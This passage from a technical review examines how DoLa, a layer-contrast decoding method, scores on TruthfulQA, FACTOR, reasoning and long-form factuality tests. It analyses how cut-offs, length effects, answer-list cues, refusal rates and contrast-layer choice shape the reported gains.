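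With the softmax, the totals still favour short answers. But unlike sums of raw contrast scores, which don't correspond to any probability, each total is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly that answer when sampling with that method.

### What a token scored at −1,000 does to MC2

The plausibility cut-off can distort MC2 as well, because each token that fails it scores −1,000. If an answer has $m$ failing tokens and its other tokens add up to $r$, its total is $r - 1000m$. MC2 exponentiates the totals, so each additional failing token multiplies the answer's weight by $e^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-434}$. Only the answers with the fewest failing tokens therefore have appreciable weight. With a length bonus of 10.4 per token, an answer would need almost a hundred extra tokens to make up for one failure.

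The champagne question used earlier to explain MC2 can show what this means. Suppose its five reference answers now have these invented contrast scores:

| Reference answer | Label | Failing tokens | Sum of the other tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It does nothing to the bubbles | true, marked as best | 1 | 2.0 | −998.0 |
| The champagne goes flat anyway | true | 1 | 1.5 | −998.5 |
| It has no effect on how long the champagne stays fizzy | true | 2 | 3.0 | −1,997.0 |
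| It keeps the champagne fizzy | false | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| It stops the gas from escaping | false | 1 | 0.5 | −999.5 |

The fourth answer has no failing token and gets all the weight, so MC2 is 0. Suppose its word "keeps" had a probability of 0.041, just above the threshold of 0.040, when the most likely token had 0.40. If the probability of "keeps" were 0.039, the word would fail and the answer's total would drop to about −999.2 (if "keeps" had contributed 0.2). Four answers would then tie at one failure each, and their other tokens would determine how the weight is split. This change of 0.002 in one probability would raise MC2 from 0 to 0.75.

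Failing tokens are probably common in such lists, because a true statement can begin in many ways and the model will favour some of them. If it gives "No" a probability of 0.60 as the first word, every answer that starts with a word below 0.06 loses 1,000 points. Longer answers also have more chances to fail, so the cut-off puts them at a disadvantage, although the missing softmax favours them.

Over a whole benchmark, MC2 then becomes a count. It approaches the share of questions on which a true answer has the fewest failing tokens, with ties adding fractions. Da Silva and colleagues' tests of different cut-offs on LLaMA-7B, all with the softmax, show a pattern that fits:

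| α | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no cut-off) | 31.8 | 52.0 | 28.0 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 44.1 | 19.3 |
| 0.5 | 23.0 | 50.7 | 17.5 |
| 0.9 | 24.7 | 55.6 | 18.5 |

Between α = 0.1 and α = 0.9, MC2 rises by more than 11 points while MC1 and MC3 fall slightly. At 0.9, usually only the model's first choice passes, and the softmax then gives that token a probability of 1, so its score is 0. If failing tokens get −1,000 here too, an answer's total is roughly −1,000 times the number of its tokens that weren't the model's first choice. The early layer would then contribute almost nothing to the total, yet MC2 is 15 points higher than with plain decoding.

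Chuang and colleagues give α as 0.1, but their LLaMA-7B results with the softmax (31.9, 52.2 and 28.2) match the row without a cut-off in the same table to within 0.2 points on every metric. In the row for 0.1, DoLa shows no gain on MC1 or MC3. The most likely explanation is that the original TruthfulQA evaluation ran without an effective cut-off. The commands on Chuang and colleagues' code page do not set α for this test, so it takes the program's default.

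The two programs may also differ. Da Silva and colleagues' printed formula compares the early layer's probability with the threshold, while DoLa uses the final layer's. If their code follows that formula, their cut-off would remove different tokens than DoLa's. That could explain the low scores at 0.1, but the close match at 0 would then be a coincidence.

On FACTOR, the cut-off has the opposite effect. In Da Silva and colleagues' rerun of LLaMA-7B on the news passages, plain decoding scored 58.5%, DoLa without a cut-off 58.8%, and DoLa with α at 0.1 62.5%. With the softmax in place, the rerun reproduces the original gain only when the cut-off is active. The cut-off may help the contrast by removing unreliable ratios, or counting implausible tokens may itself help identify the true continuation. A run with the cut-off but no contrast would distinguish between these explanations.

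### Weaknesses in TruthfulQA's answer lists

TruthfulQA was designed for free-form replies, and many of its reference answers paraphrase others so that graders would recognise different wordings. In the multiple-choice form, these paraphrases affect the score even if the scoring rule is sound. If the champagne list gained a third false answer, "The bubbles last longer", with a probability of 0.020, plain MC2 would fall from 0.60 to 0.50 although the model had not changed.

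Paraphrased options also reveal the answer to anyone who sees the whole list. If only one option can be right, then "It keeps the champagne fizzy", "The champagne stays bubbly" and "The bubbles last longer" must all be wrong, because if one were right, all three would be. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree using such clues could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden, and that a working version reached about two thirds. Turner advised researchers to stop using the original multiple-choice form.

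Owain Evans, James Chua and Stephanie Lin replied the same week in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, releasing a version with two options per question, one true and one false. They chose each false option by hand to express the relevant misconception and, where possible, to resemble the true one in format and length. They recommended the new version but argued that past results were probably valid, because models performed very similarly on both versions.

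They argued in part that extra options should help a model that exploits paraphrases, but that nearly all the models did better with two options. This is fairly weak evidence, because guessing scores 50% with two options and only about 20% with five, so a model could benefit from the paraphrases and still score lower with five. The dispute matters less for DoLa because the model never saw the options together and could not look for the odd one out.

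The two-option version also contains clues to the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on half of the items, showing it the two options but never the question. It picked the true option in 83% of the remaining items. Some of this accuracy may come from knowledge rather than clues, since a statement like "Breaking a mirror brings bad luck" is recognisably false without the question. Chandak and colleagues also note that a model does not necessarily use such shortcuts when it can see the question.

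A later test removed most of that ambiguity. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, gave a simple classifier only six measurements of each answer's wording, such as the number of negations, the amount of hedging and the length. Without access to the question or the meaning of the answer, the classifier separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the count of negative words lowered accuracy the most, to 62.5%, while removing the word count lowered it by less than a percentage point. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

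Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance is partly natural, because the right response to a misconception is often "no". But a method can still gain on TruthfulQA by favouring a style, so the researchers removed the pairs that most strengthened these cues. This left 476 of 790 pairs and lowered the classifier's score to 52.2%. Fourteen models ranked similarly on the reduced and full sets, with a correlation of 0.915. However, the cues can mislead a system that learns from the benchmark. On new questions that reversed the cues, a classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% after training on all the pairs and 45.0% after training on the reduced set.

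DoLa does not train on TruthfulQA, but its scoring could benefit from the same imbalances. According to the project page, the true answers are also slightly longer, even in a version whose authors tried to match lengths. Da Silva and colleagues found questions on which raw scoring succeeded because the right answer was the longest. A contrast that happened to raise the scores of "no" and "not" would also do well on the test without giving the model better access to facts. Running DoLa on the 476 pairs, with the softmax, would help test both possibilities.

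### What ranking listed answers can show about generated text

A likelihood test scores the probabilities a model assigns to supplied answers. Because the model writes nothing, no person or second model has to judge its output, and the test takes few resources and is repeatable. If a decoding method raises true answers above false ones on many questions, under a scoring rule that does not reward length or style, the contrast between layers must contain some information about truth. The MC1 gain at 7B, which remains after the softmax is applied, is evidence of this kind for one model.

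The ranking may still involve answers that the model would never give. Suppose the true answer to a question has a probability of 0.0008 and the listed false answer 0.0010, while the model's own reply is a different false answer with a probability of 0.20. A method that raised the true answer to 0.0012 would raise the MC1 score from 0 to 1, but the user would still read the same false reply. Errors also accumulate differently, because the evaluator supplies the earlier words of each listed answer regardless of what the method would have chosen, while in generated text one bad choice affects everything after it.

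Chandak and colleagues measured how well different test formats agree with the correctness of free-form answers. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and scored agreement with Scott's π, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Picking the most likely listed answer, the format closest to MC1, scored 0.07. Showing all the options at once scored 0.26, and asking about each option separately scored 0.43. When the model wrote its own answer and a small second model compared it with the reference answer, agreement was 0.97.

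The figure of 0.07 probably exaggerates the problem for TruthfulQA, because its short answers depend mostly on recall, while competition mathematics usually requires written working, which a likelihood test doesn't allow. But the gap is wide enough that a gain in MC1, MC2 or MC3 cannot replace a test of what the model writes. Multiple-choice tests also cannot detect several possible side effects of DoLa, such as repeated sentences or more frequent refusals, because the evaluator supplies the words.

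## Tests on generated text: short answers, reasoning and long replies

When a model writes its own answers, someone has to judge whether they are true. Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on text that models generated for short-answer questions, reasoning problems and chat replies, using the four original LLaMA models. The gain of 12 to 17 percentage points reported in their abstract comes from the short answers.

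### Short answers: truthful and informative

TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it contains no false statements. A model could therefore score 100% for truthfulness by answering every question with "I have no comment", so the benchmark also scores whether an answer is informative, which a refusal is not. Both scores come from versions of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on labelled answers. The main score, "truthful times informative", is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative.

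Subtracting that share from the truthful share gives the percentage of answers that were true but uninformative, most of them refusals. The table shows this breakdown for each model in per cent, with plain decoding first and DoLa second.

| Model | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26.9 → 40.8 | 3.5 → 1.3 | 69.6 → 57.9 |
| LLaMA-13B | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.4 → 4.2 | 61.2 → 51.2 |
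| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 49.1 | 30.8 → 7.3 | 37.5 → 43.6 |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.8 → 49.2 | 15.4 → 5.1 | 49.8 → 45.7 |

DoLa did make the 7B and 13B models more truthful. The share of truthful answers rose from 30.4% to 42.1% at 7B and from 38.8% to 48.8% at 13B. Both models rarely refused to answer even without DoLa.

The gain at 33B is the largest of the four, but it came from fewer refusals. The model answered "I have no comment" to 38.1% of the questions with plain decoding and to 8.2% with DoLa. The informative share rose from 69.0% to 92.4%, while the truthful share fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Over 817 questions, DoLa produced about 192 fewer true but uninformative answers, 142 more true and informative ones, and 50 more false ones. The score still rose because a refusal and a falsehood both count as zero. Plain decoding would be better on this model for anyone who prefers no answer to a false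 one.

At 33B, 46% of the informative answers were true under plain decoding and 53% under DoLa. But the two methods answered different sets of questions, so the rise may only mean that the model had refused questions under plain decoding that it could have answered. At 65B, about 10 points of the 14-point gain came from fewer uninformative answers and four from fewer false ones.

Examples from LLaMA-33B show both effects. Plain decoding gave 4 July 1776 as the date the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, while DoLa gave the correct date, 2 August. For a question about the effects of red shoes, plain decoding produced "no comment", but DoLa produced the claim that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the judge marked as false.

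It is not clear why DoLa reduces refusals. The standard prompt includes "I have no comment" as a possible reply, so a model that refuses is copying a phrase from the prompt. The contrast may discourage copying, because the probabilities of copied words often rise little after the middle layers. The repetition penalty could have the same effect if it also applies to words in the prompt. Testing plain decoding with the penalty on TruthfulQA would help separate the two explanations, but Chuang and colleagues report that comparison only for reasoning problems.

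The two-model method, with LLaMA-7B as the amateur, instead raised refusals to 62.7% at 33B. The truthful share rose to 81.5%, but only 36.7% of answers were both truthful and informative. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the larger model follows the prompt better than the smaller one, so subtracting the smaller model's scores strengthens the refusal that the prompt suggests. At 13B, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative was 44.4%, almost the same as DoLa's 44.6%.

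On LLaMA-7B, DoLa scored 40.8% without using labelled answers, close to the 43.5% for inference-time intervention, which shifts a model's internal activations in a direction learned from labelled TruthfulQA answers. Chuang and colleagues also tried DoLa on MPT-7B, a model from another developer. The share of truthful answers rose from 37.3% to 53.4% and the combined score from 26.6% to 46.0%, so most of the gain in the combined score came from fewer false answers.

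All these figures depend on the trained judge, and the published totals suggest that it made some mistakes. LLaMA-33B refused 38.1% of the questions with plain decoding, yet the judge marked only 31.0% of its answers as uninformative. The judge must have marked some refusals as informative, unless the count of refusals includes replies that also gave some information. OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3-based evaluation, so other researchers can't check this with the same tool, and Da Silva and colleagues left generated answers out of their replication for this reason. Later studies use different judges, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from 2023.

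### Reasoning problems

Chuang and colleagues used two tests in which the model writes out its reasoning before giving an answer. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that require several facts to answer. GSM8K contains school-level arithmetic word problems. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Model | StrategyQA: plain | Two-model | DoLa | GSM8K: plain | Two-model | DoLa |
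|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 60.1 | – | 64.1 | 10.8 | – | 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 66.6 | 60.3 | 67.6 | 16.7 | 9.1 | 18.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 69.9 | 66.7 | 72.1 | 33.8 | 28.4 | 35.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 70.5 | 70.5 | 72.9 | 51.2 | 44.0 | 54.0 |

DoLa improved seven of the eight results, but most of the gains are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a single score has a standard error of roughly one point, and a gain of 1.3 or 1.7 points could easily be chance. The largest gain was 4 points, by the 7B model on StrategyQA, and the same model did slightly worse on GSM8K. Knowing more facts would help less with GSM8K's arithmetic than with StrategyQA's questions, but the larger models gained about as much on GSM8K as on StrategyQA.

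The two-model method reduced accuracy in five of six comparisons and left the sixth unchanged. Chuang and colleagues think this is because LLaMA-7B can already reason to some extent, so subtracting its predictions also removes some of the larger model's reasoning. Their follow-up test supports this explanation. Replacing LLaMA-7B with a 1.3-billion-parameter amateur model raised the two-model score on GSM8K from 28.4% to 34.9% at 33B, slightly above plain decoding and close to DoLa. In these tests, DoLa took its contrast layer from the lower part of the network, where Chuang and colleagues expect little reasoning ability.

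The repetition penalty helped DoLa on both tests but hurt plain decoding. The two-model method gained slightly from it but remained below plain decoding. Comparing each method at its best setting is reasonable, and for plain decoding here that means no penalty. But DoLa's published scores then reflect both the contrast and the penalty, and the contrast alone gains less. The penalty alone doesn't explain the improvement either, since it lowered plain decoding's scores.

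### Chat replies judged by GPT-4

To test longer replies, Chuang and colleagues used Vicuna QA, a set of 80 open-ended questions for chatbots. GPT-4 compared each LLaMA model's replies with and without DoLa, and rated those with DoLa better overall, most clearly at 13B and 33B. With no validation questions available, the researchers used the lower range of candidate layers, which had worked best on GSM8K.

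GPT-4 may have preferred DoLa's replies partly because they read better, so its overall preference does not show that they were more factual. In a separate test on the same 80 questions, Chuang and colleagues told GPT-4 to rate only grammar and cohesion, from 1 to 10, and to ignore factual accuracy. DoLa raised the average score from 7.06 to 7.98 at 13B and from 6.89 to 7.84 at 33B, the two model sizes at which GPT-4 had most clearly preferred DoLa overall. The gain at 7B was smaller, from 6.44 to 6.96, and the 65B score barely changed, from 8.04 to 8.01.

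Chuang and colleagues also show DoLa replies that GPT-4 rated below those from plain decoding. These replies tended to add detailed factual information that was less relevant to the question, which would be a flaw in a chatbot even if every added detail were true.

### What the plausibility cut-off does by itself

DoLa's cut-off, which removes very unlikely tokens before sampling, could also explain the Vicuna QA result, even if the early layer contributed nothing. Unlike the short-answer and reasoning tests, this comparison used random sampling, at a temperature of 0.7 (which makes likely tokens somewhat likelier). Plain sampling can draw a very unlikely token at any point, and the rest of the reply then has to continue from it. If such tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, a 200-token reply has an 87% chance of containing at least one.

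This problem does not affect the greedy tests, because the cut-off alone never changes a greedy choice. The Vicuna QA test lacks a control that samples from the final layer with the cut-off but without the contrast.

Two studies have run that control on other contrastive methods, in models that answer questions about images. These methods subtract the prediction the same model makes when it has a worse input or less of the image. Visual contrastive decoding adds noise to the image, instruction contrastive decoding adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding keeps only the least informative parts of the image. All three use the same kind of cut-off as DoLa.

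Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested contrastive decoding methods on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. In one example, LLaVA-v1.5-7B was asked about a mobile phone that was not in the picture, and it gave "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Plain sampling would answer wrongly about once in eleven attempts. With α at 0.1, the cut-off removes any answer less than a tenth as probable as the top one. The threshold here is 9.12%, so "Yes" is removed and the model always answers correctly.

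Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, the cut-off alone raised accuracy by 1.4 points. The full methods raised it by 2.0 points with image noise, 1.2 with fewer image parts and 0.9 with misleading instructions. Yin and colleagues conclude that the cut-off accounts for nearly all the improvement under sampling. In their results, this holds for two of the methods, but the image-noise method gained about half a point more than the cut-off alone.

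In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the test to free-form captions, which are closer to chat replies. They had three models describe 500 photographs and measured the percentage of captions that mentioned an object not in the photograph. The table gives these percentages; lower is better.

| Decoding method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
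|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Image-noise contrast, with cut-off | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Fewer-image-parts contrast, with cut-off | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The cut-off alone did better than both contrasts on two models and fell between them on the third. Greedy decoding did best on all three. Bendre and colleagues then kept the cut-off but replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size. On LLaVA, this lowered the error rate from 57.2% to 51.4% for the image-noise method and hardly changed it for the other (51.8% to 51.5%). The benefit of these methods evidently did not come from the information in the subtracted prediction.

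Neither study tested DoLa, so the results may not apply to it. The methods they tested generally add a contrast to the model's original scores, whereas DoLa ranks the tokens that pass the cut-off using only the ratio between two layers. Its contrast therefore has more influence over which word comes next. The cut-off's effect also varies between models. On LLaVA-Bench, where a language model grades open-ended replies about images, the cut-off alone raised the score by 6.7 points on Qwen2.5-VL but by less than one point on the other two models. The studies give good reason to doubt that DoLa's Vicuna QA result came from the contrast, but only running the same control on DoLa could show whether it did.

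### Independent tests on biographies and other answers

Da Silva and colleagues cite two earlier papers as having applied DoLa to fine-tuned models with little or no improvement. One of them, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), reports mixed results. It used DoLa as a baseline for its own training method. In its tests, 7-billion-parameter Llama models wrote short biographies of 59 people and answered questions about 50 medical conditions. The texts were scored with a procedure called FActScore, in which GPT-3.5 split each text into separate claims and a smaller model checked them against Wikipedia. For medical answers, a claim also had to be relevant to count as correct.

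The table shows the average percentage of correct claims without and with DoLa. "Example-tuned" models were trained on sample answers, and "factuality-tuned" models were also trained to prefer answers with a higher share of supported claims.

| Model | Biographies | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, example-tuned | 56.8 → 75.4 | 63.0 → 57.6 |
| Llama-2, example-tuned | 70.1 → 69.6 | 63.5 → 69.0 |
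| Llama-2-Chat | 74.8 → 80.2 | 63.6 → 58.2 |
| Llama-1, factuality-tuned | 81.2 → 86.4 | 70.7 → 76.7 |
| Llama-2, factuality-tuned | 89.5 → 86.5 | 78.3 → 79.4 |

DoLa improved six of the ten results and worsened four. The biggest gain was on Llama-1 biographies, where the model also wrote much less. Incorrect claims fell from 12.2 to 3.8 per biography and correct ones from 13.8 to 11.8, so accuracy improved because most of the lost claims were false. On medical questions, the same model lost more correct claims than incorrect ones.

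The smaller changes are hard to interpret because the automatic scores are imprecise. Tian and colleagues asked people to check some of the texts from Llama-1 before and after factuality training. On medical answers, the improvement was 18 points according to the human raters and 27 according to FActScore. A change of five or six points from DoLa is smaller than that nine-point difference. Factuality training alone scored higher than DoLa alone in all four comparisons on the example-tuned models, although, unlike DoLa, it requires new training data.

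The other citation gives little support for a claim about decoding. *LISA* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes models with less memory by updating only a few randomly chosen middle layers at a time. Its main experiments compare this method with other training methods, not with other ways of choosing the next word.

A newer comparison is less favourable to DoLa. *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline on three instruction-tuned models. The tests were TruthfulQA, scored by a language model, biographies scored with FActScore, and FreshQA, which asks about current and changing facts. The table gives the score for greedy decoding first and DoLa second.

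| Model | TruthfulQA, truthful times informative | FreshQA, strict | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4 → 39.3 | 30.0 → 16.8 | 47.1 → 47.3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 41.6 → 43.0 | 26.3 → 26.0 | 47.0 → 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7 → 34.3 | 24.3 → 21.8 | 40.7 → 28.6 |

Only two of the nine scores rose, by 1.4 and 0.2 points. On Llama-3.1, DoLa lowered both the truthful share, from 62.9% to 57.2%, and the informative share, from 69.9% to 65.0%. Both shares also fell on Qwen2.5, so the losses do not come simply from the models answering questions they would otherwise have refused.

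In one published example, Llama-3.1 was asked which country in Northern Europe has had the best results since 2015 in PISA, an international test of school pupils. The reference answer is Estonia. Greedy decoding gave Finland. DoLa gave Iceland, which is also wrong, and its sentence was worse, ending in a confused string of claims about being first or second.

Ryu and colleagues also report short-answer tests, where scores depend heavily on the format of the reply. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, DoLa raised Llama-3.1's exact-match score from 35.7 to 47.3 but lowered a second score, which gives partial credit for matching words, from 54.6 to 49.4. The two scores can move in opposite directions because exact match gives no credit to a correct answer inside a longer sentence. DoLa lowered both scores for the other two models.

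Ryu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and researchers often tune a baseline less carefully than their own method, so a poor candidate range could account for some of DoLa's losses. Even so, the steep drops on FreshQA and on Qwen2.5's biographies show that DoLa can considerably worsen a newer model's output. Both this study and Tian and colleagues' study used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so neither tests the gains that Chuang and colleagues reported at 33B and 65B.

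## Experiments on which layer to contrast with

DoLa subtracts the prediction of one earlier layer, and its results can depend heavily on the choice of layer. When Da Silva and colleagues moved LLaMA-7B's candidate range from the lower half of the network to the upper half, accuracy on FACTOR's news passages fell from 62.5% to 53.7%, compared with 58.5% for plain decoding. DoLa usually picks the most divergent layer in a candidate range. Researchers have compared this rule with using one fixed layer, the word embedding alone, a random layer, or the most divergent of all the early layers. Others have chosen the layer by a different signal, such as the model's attention. These experiments all use one contrast layer per token, while later methods use many layers at once.

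### Choosing the candidate range

Chuang and colleagues validated the layer ranges on each half of the TruthfulQA and FACTOR data. At every LLaMA size, the highest range did best on both halves of TruthfulQA, and the lowest did best on both halves of FACTOR. For GSM8K and StrategyQA, they validated on a random tenth of GSM8K's training problems, where the lowest range again did best. The pattern was the same for MPT-7B.

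Chuang and colleagues' explanation is that predictions for names and dates keep changing in the top layers, unlike those for the ordinary words that fill FACTOR's long sentences. When LLaMA-7B names the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its intermediate predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" still differ greatly from the final prediction in the last few layers. Short TruthfulQA answers often depend on a name or date, so contrasting with a high layer can isolate the late changes that matter. Worked solutions to arithmetic problems also contain many ordinary words, which may be why low layers also worked better on GSM8K.

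Da Silva and colleagues' reruns support the part of this explanation about FACTOR. The table shows DoLa's percentage accuracy on the news passages with α set to 0.1.

| Model | Lower half | Middle half | Upper half | All early layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 62.5 | 59.3 | 53.7 | 57.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 46.4 | 40.0 | 37.0 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.8 | 60.5 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.5 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
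| Mistral-7B | 76.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| OLMo-7B | 66.4 | 66.5 | 66.3 | 66.4 |

On LLaMA-7B, Pythia and Qwen2, contrasting with layers from the upper half scored 9 to 18 points lower than contrasting with layers from the lower half. On the other models, the choice of layers changed the score by less than a point. Among larger models, moving from the lowest quarter of the layers to the highest cut Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 80.8% to 61.9% but changed Llama-3-70B's by less than half a point.

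The evidence for high ranges on TruthfulQA is weaker. In the same reruns, which included the softmax, LLaMA-7B scored 25.5 on MC1 with the upper half and 23.8 with the lower half, a difference of only 14 questions.

Sakai and colleagues repeated the validation on ten models. DoLa did best with an upper range on TruthfulQA for six of them and with a lower range on FACTOR for eight. Both results held only for the four LLaMA models and Phi-2, and both were reversed for Llama-3.1-8B. For some models, the choice of range probably makes little difference. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, DoLa used the lower half and one of Sakai and colleagues' own rules used the upper half, but their scores differed by at most 0.1 points on MC1, MC2 and MC3.

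### One fixed layer for every token

DoLa-static, the fixed-layer version, uses the early layer that scores best on validation questions throughout decoding. Hugging Face's code also keeps to one layer if the user lists only one. The table gives Chuang and colleagues' LLaMA results in per cent, with DoLa-static first and the usual DoLa second.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
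|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 34.5 / 32.2 | 68.3 / 63.8 | 40.0 / 32.1 | 62.5 / 62.0 | 62.7 / 62.2 | 62.8 / 64.1 | 10.2 / 10.5 |
| 13B | 33.0 / 28.9 | 66.9 / 64.9 | 38.4 / 34.8 | 63.6 / 62.5 | 65.8 / 66.2 | 67.4 / 67.6 | 19.5 / 18.0 |
| 33B | 27.9 / 30.5 | 61.9 / 62.3 | 33.7 / 34.0 | 66.2 / 65.4 | 71.3 / 70.3 | 70.2 / 72.1 | 33.7 / 35.5 |
| 65B | 29.3 / 31.1 | 63.7 / 64.6 | 35.7 / 34.3 | 67.5 / 66.2 | 73.5 / 72.4 | 72.1 / 72.9 | 51.8 / 54.0 |

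The fixed layer did better than the usual rule in seven of the eight FACTOR comparisons and seven of the twelve on TruthfulQA. The usual rule did better in seven of the eight reasoning comparisons, and did worse only on GSM8K at 13B.

Chuang and colleagues call the fixed layer slightly better on TruthfulQA and FACTOR, but its lead on TruthfulQA was large in the two smaller models. In validation, layer 30 did best on both halves of the questions at 7B, and layer 38 did best on both at 13B, in each case two layers before the end. In the larger models, the best layer differed between the halves. It was layer 50 for one and 38 for the other at 33B, and 36 and 72 at 65B, where the fixed layer did worse on most measures. A fixed layer seems to work well when the same layer does best in validation on different sets of questions.

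Layer 30's result at 7B is also harder to explain by a reward for long answers. DoLa's usual MC2 and MC3 scores are only about two points higher than Da Silva and colleagues' scores with a length bonus and no early layer, while layer 30's are seven and ten points higher. Testing a fixed layer with the softmax restored would be better evidence, but neither group reports those scores.

The main drawback of using a fixed layer is that the best choice depends on the validation questions. Layer 10 worked best for LLaMA-7B on one random tenth of GSM8K's training problems, but on another tenth layer 2 was best and layer 10 lowered accuracy. The usual rule came close to the best fixed layer's accuracy on both subsets. Each subset has about 750 problems, so an accuracy near 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point. Chance could easily change which of the 16 layers ranks first.

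Chuang and colleagues made the divergence rule their main method because it depends less on having validation data that matches the test data, and because it needs two to four runs instead of 16 to 40. The reasoning results support that choice. On FACTOR, the extra runs would have raised scores by about 0.7 points on average.

### The word embedding, or all the early layers

*Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Das, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes the readout at layer 0, the word embedding, as close to a bigram distribution, which predicts each token from the one before it. If DoLa works by isolating facts that enter late in the network, contrasting with a well-chosen upper layer should work much better than contrasting with layer 0.

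The table gives MC2 and MC3 on TruthfulQA from Chuang and colleagues' ablation.

| Model | Plain decoding | Embedding only | Most divergent of all early layers | Most divergent in the chosen range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.6 / 19.2 | 61.7 / 30.1 | 63.9 / 31.2 | 63.8 / 32.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.3 / 20.8 | 62.3 / 30.2 | 62.3 / 31.0 | 64.9 / 34.8 |
| LLaMA-33B | 49.5 / 24.2 | 61.1 / 31.1 | 61.5 / 30.7 | 62.3 / 34.0 |
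| LLaMA-65B | 46.9 / 22.7 | 63.6 / 31.2 | 62.0 / 31.7 | 64.6 / 34.3 |

Contrasting with the embedding alone produced 88% to 94% of DoLa's gain on MC2 and 67% to 84% of its gain on MC3. The MC1 scores were within a point of DoLa's at every model size. All these runs left out the softmax, so the reward for length probably explains much of the gain they share. The chosen range of layers scored two to five points higher on MC3 than the embedding, which is a more realistic estimate of how much the choice of layer contributed on this test.

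Layer 0 needs different treatment in models that use the same matrix for input and output embeddings, because its readout mostly returns the token just read. If $e_x$ is the embedding of the last token $x$, the readout gives token $w$ the logit $e_w \cdot e_x$. This is usually largest when $w = x$, because the dot product is then the squared length of $e_x$.

When a model uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings, the layer 0 readout tends to predict the current word again. The final layer almost never predicts the same word twice in a row, so layer 0 would look extremely divergent and the selection rule would choose it for nearly every token. The contrast would then do little except discourage immediate repetition. Chuang and colleagues therefore excluded layer 0 for MPT-7B, and Sakai and colleagues did the same for the Gemma models and Llama-3.2-3B. Layer 0 remains a candidate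 for the original LLaMA models because their input and output matrices are separate.

### Random layers

Chuang and colleagues tested contrasting with randomly chosen layers on FACTOR to check whether the divergence rule was necessary. Compared with plain decoding, random layers lowered accuracy on the news passages by 7.3 points at 13B, 2.4 at 33B and 1.5 at 65B, and on the Wikipedia passages by 7.8, 3.4 and 5.0 points. At 7B, random layers raised accuracy by 1.7 points on news and 1.0 on Wikipedia. The divergence rule did better than random layers in all eight comparisons.

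Chuang and colleagues conclude that selecting layers by divergence is essential, but the fixed-layer results contradict this. Choosing the layer at random also adds noise. If two continuations both begin with "The", the word may get a different score in each because the program may have picked a different contrast layer. A fixed layer avoids that noise and outperformed the divergence rule on FACTOR, so the random-selection test mainly shows that switching layers at random is harmful.

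Contrasting with random layers did not lower LLaMA-7B's scores on TruthfulQA. Das and colleagues tested this in a version of DoLa that also extrapolates the final layer's probabilities. Random layers gave an MC1 of 29.3 and an MC3 of 27.4, compared with 25.6 and 19.2 for plain decoding. The embedding layer gave higher scores than random layers, at 31.3 and 29.8.

### How dynamic the rule is in practice

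Chuang and colleagues call their rule dynamic because it can choose a different layer for each token. To see how its choices vary, they ran LLaMA-7B on about 3,250 examples from CoNLL-2003, a dataset of news text with labelled names. At each token, they recorded which even-numbered early layer differed most from the final layer. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Most divergent layer | Tokens in names | Other tokens |
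|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embedding) | 35.6 | 75.6 |
| 2 to 14 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| 16 to 28 | 33.9 | 9.3 |
| 30 | 25.4 | 13.0 |

The rule treats names differently from other words when every layer is available, but DoLa normally searches only some of the layers, and its choices then vary much less. On TruthfulQA, where LLaMA-7B's range runs from layer 16 to layer 30, Sakai and colleagues found that DoLa picked layer 16, the lowest allowed, in over 80% of cases. That is somewhat more than expected from the news data, where at least 22% of ordinary tokens and 59% of name tokens had their most divergent layer above 16. The difference may come from the text or from the two groups' code.

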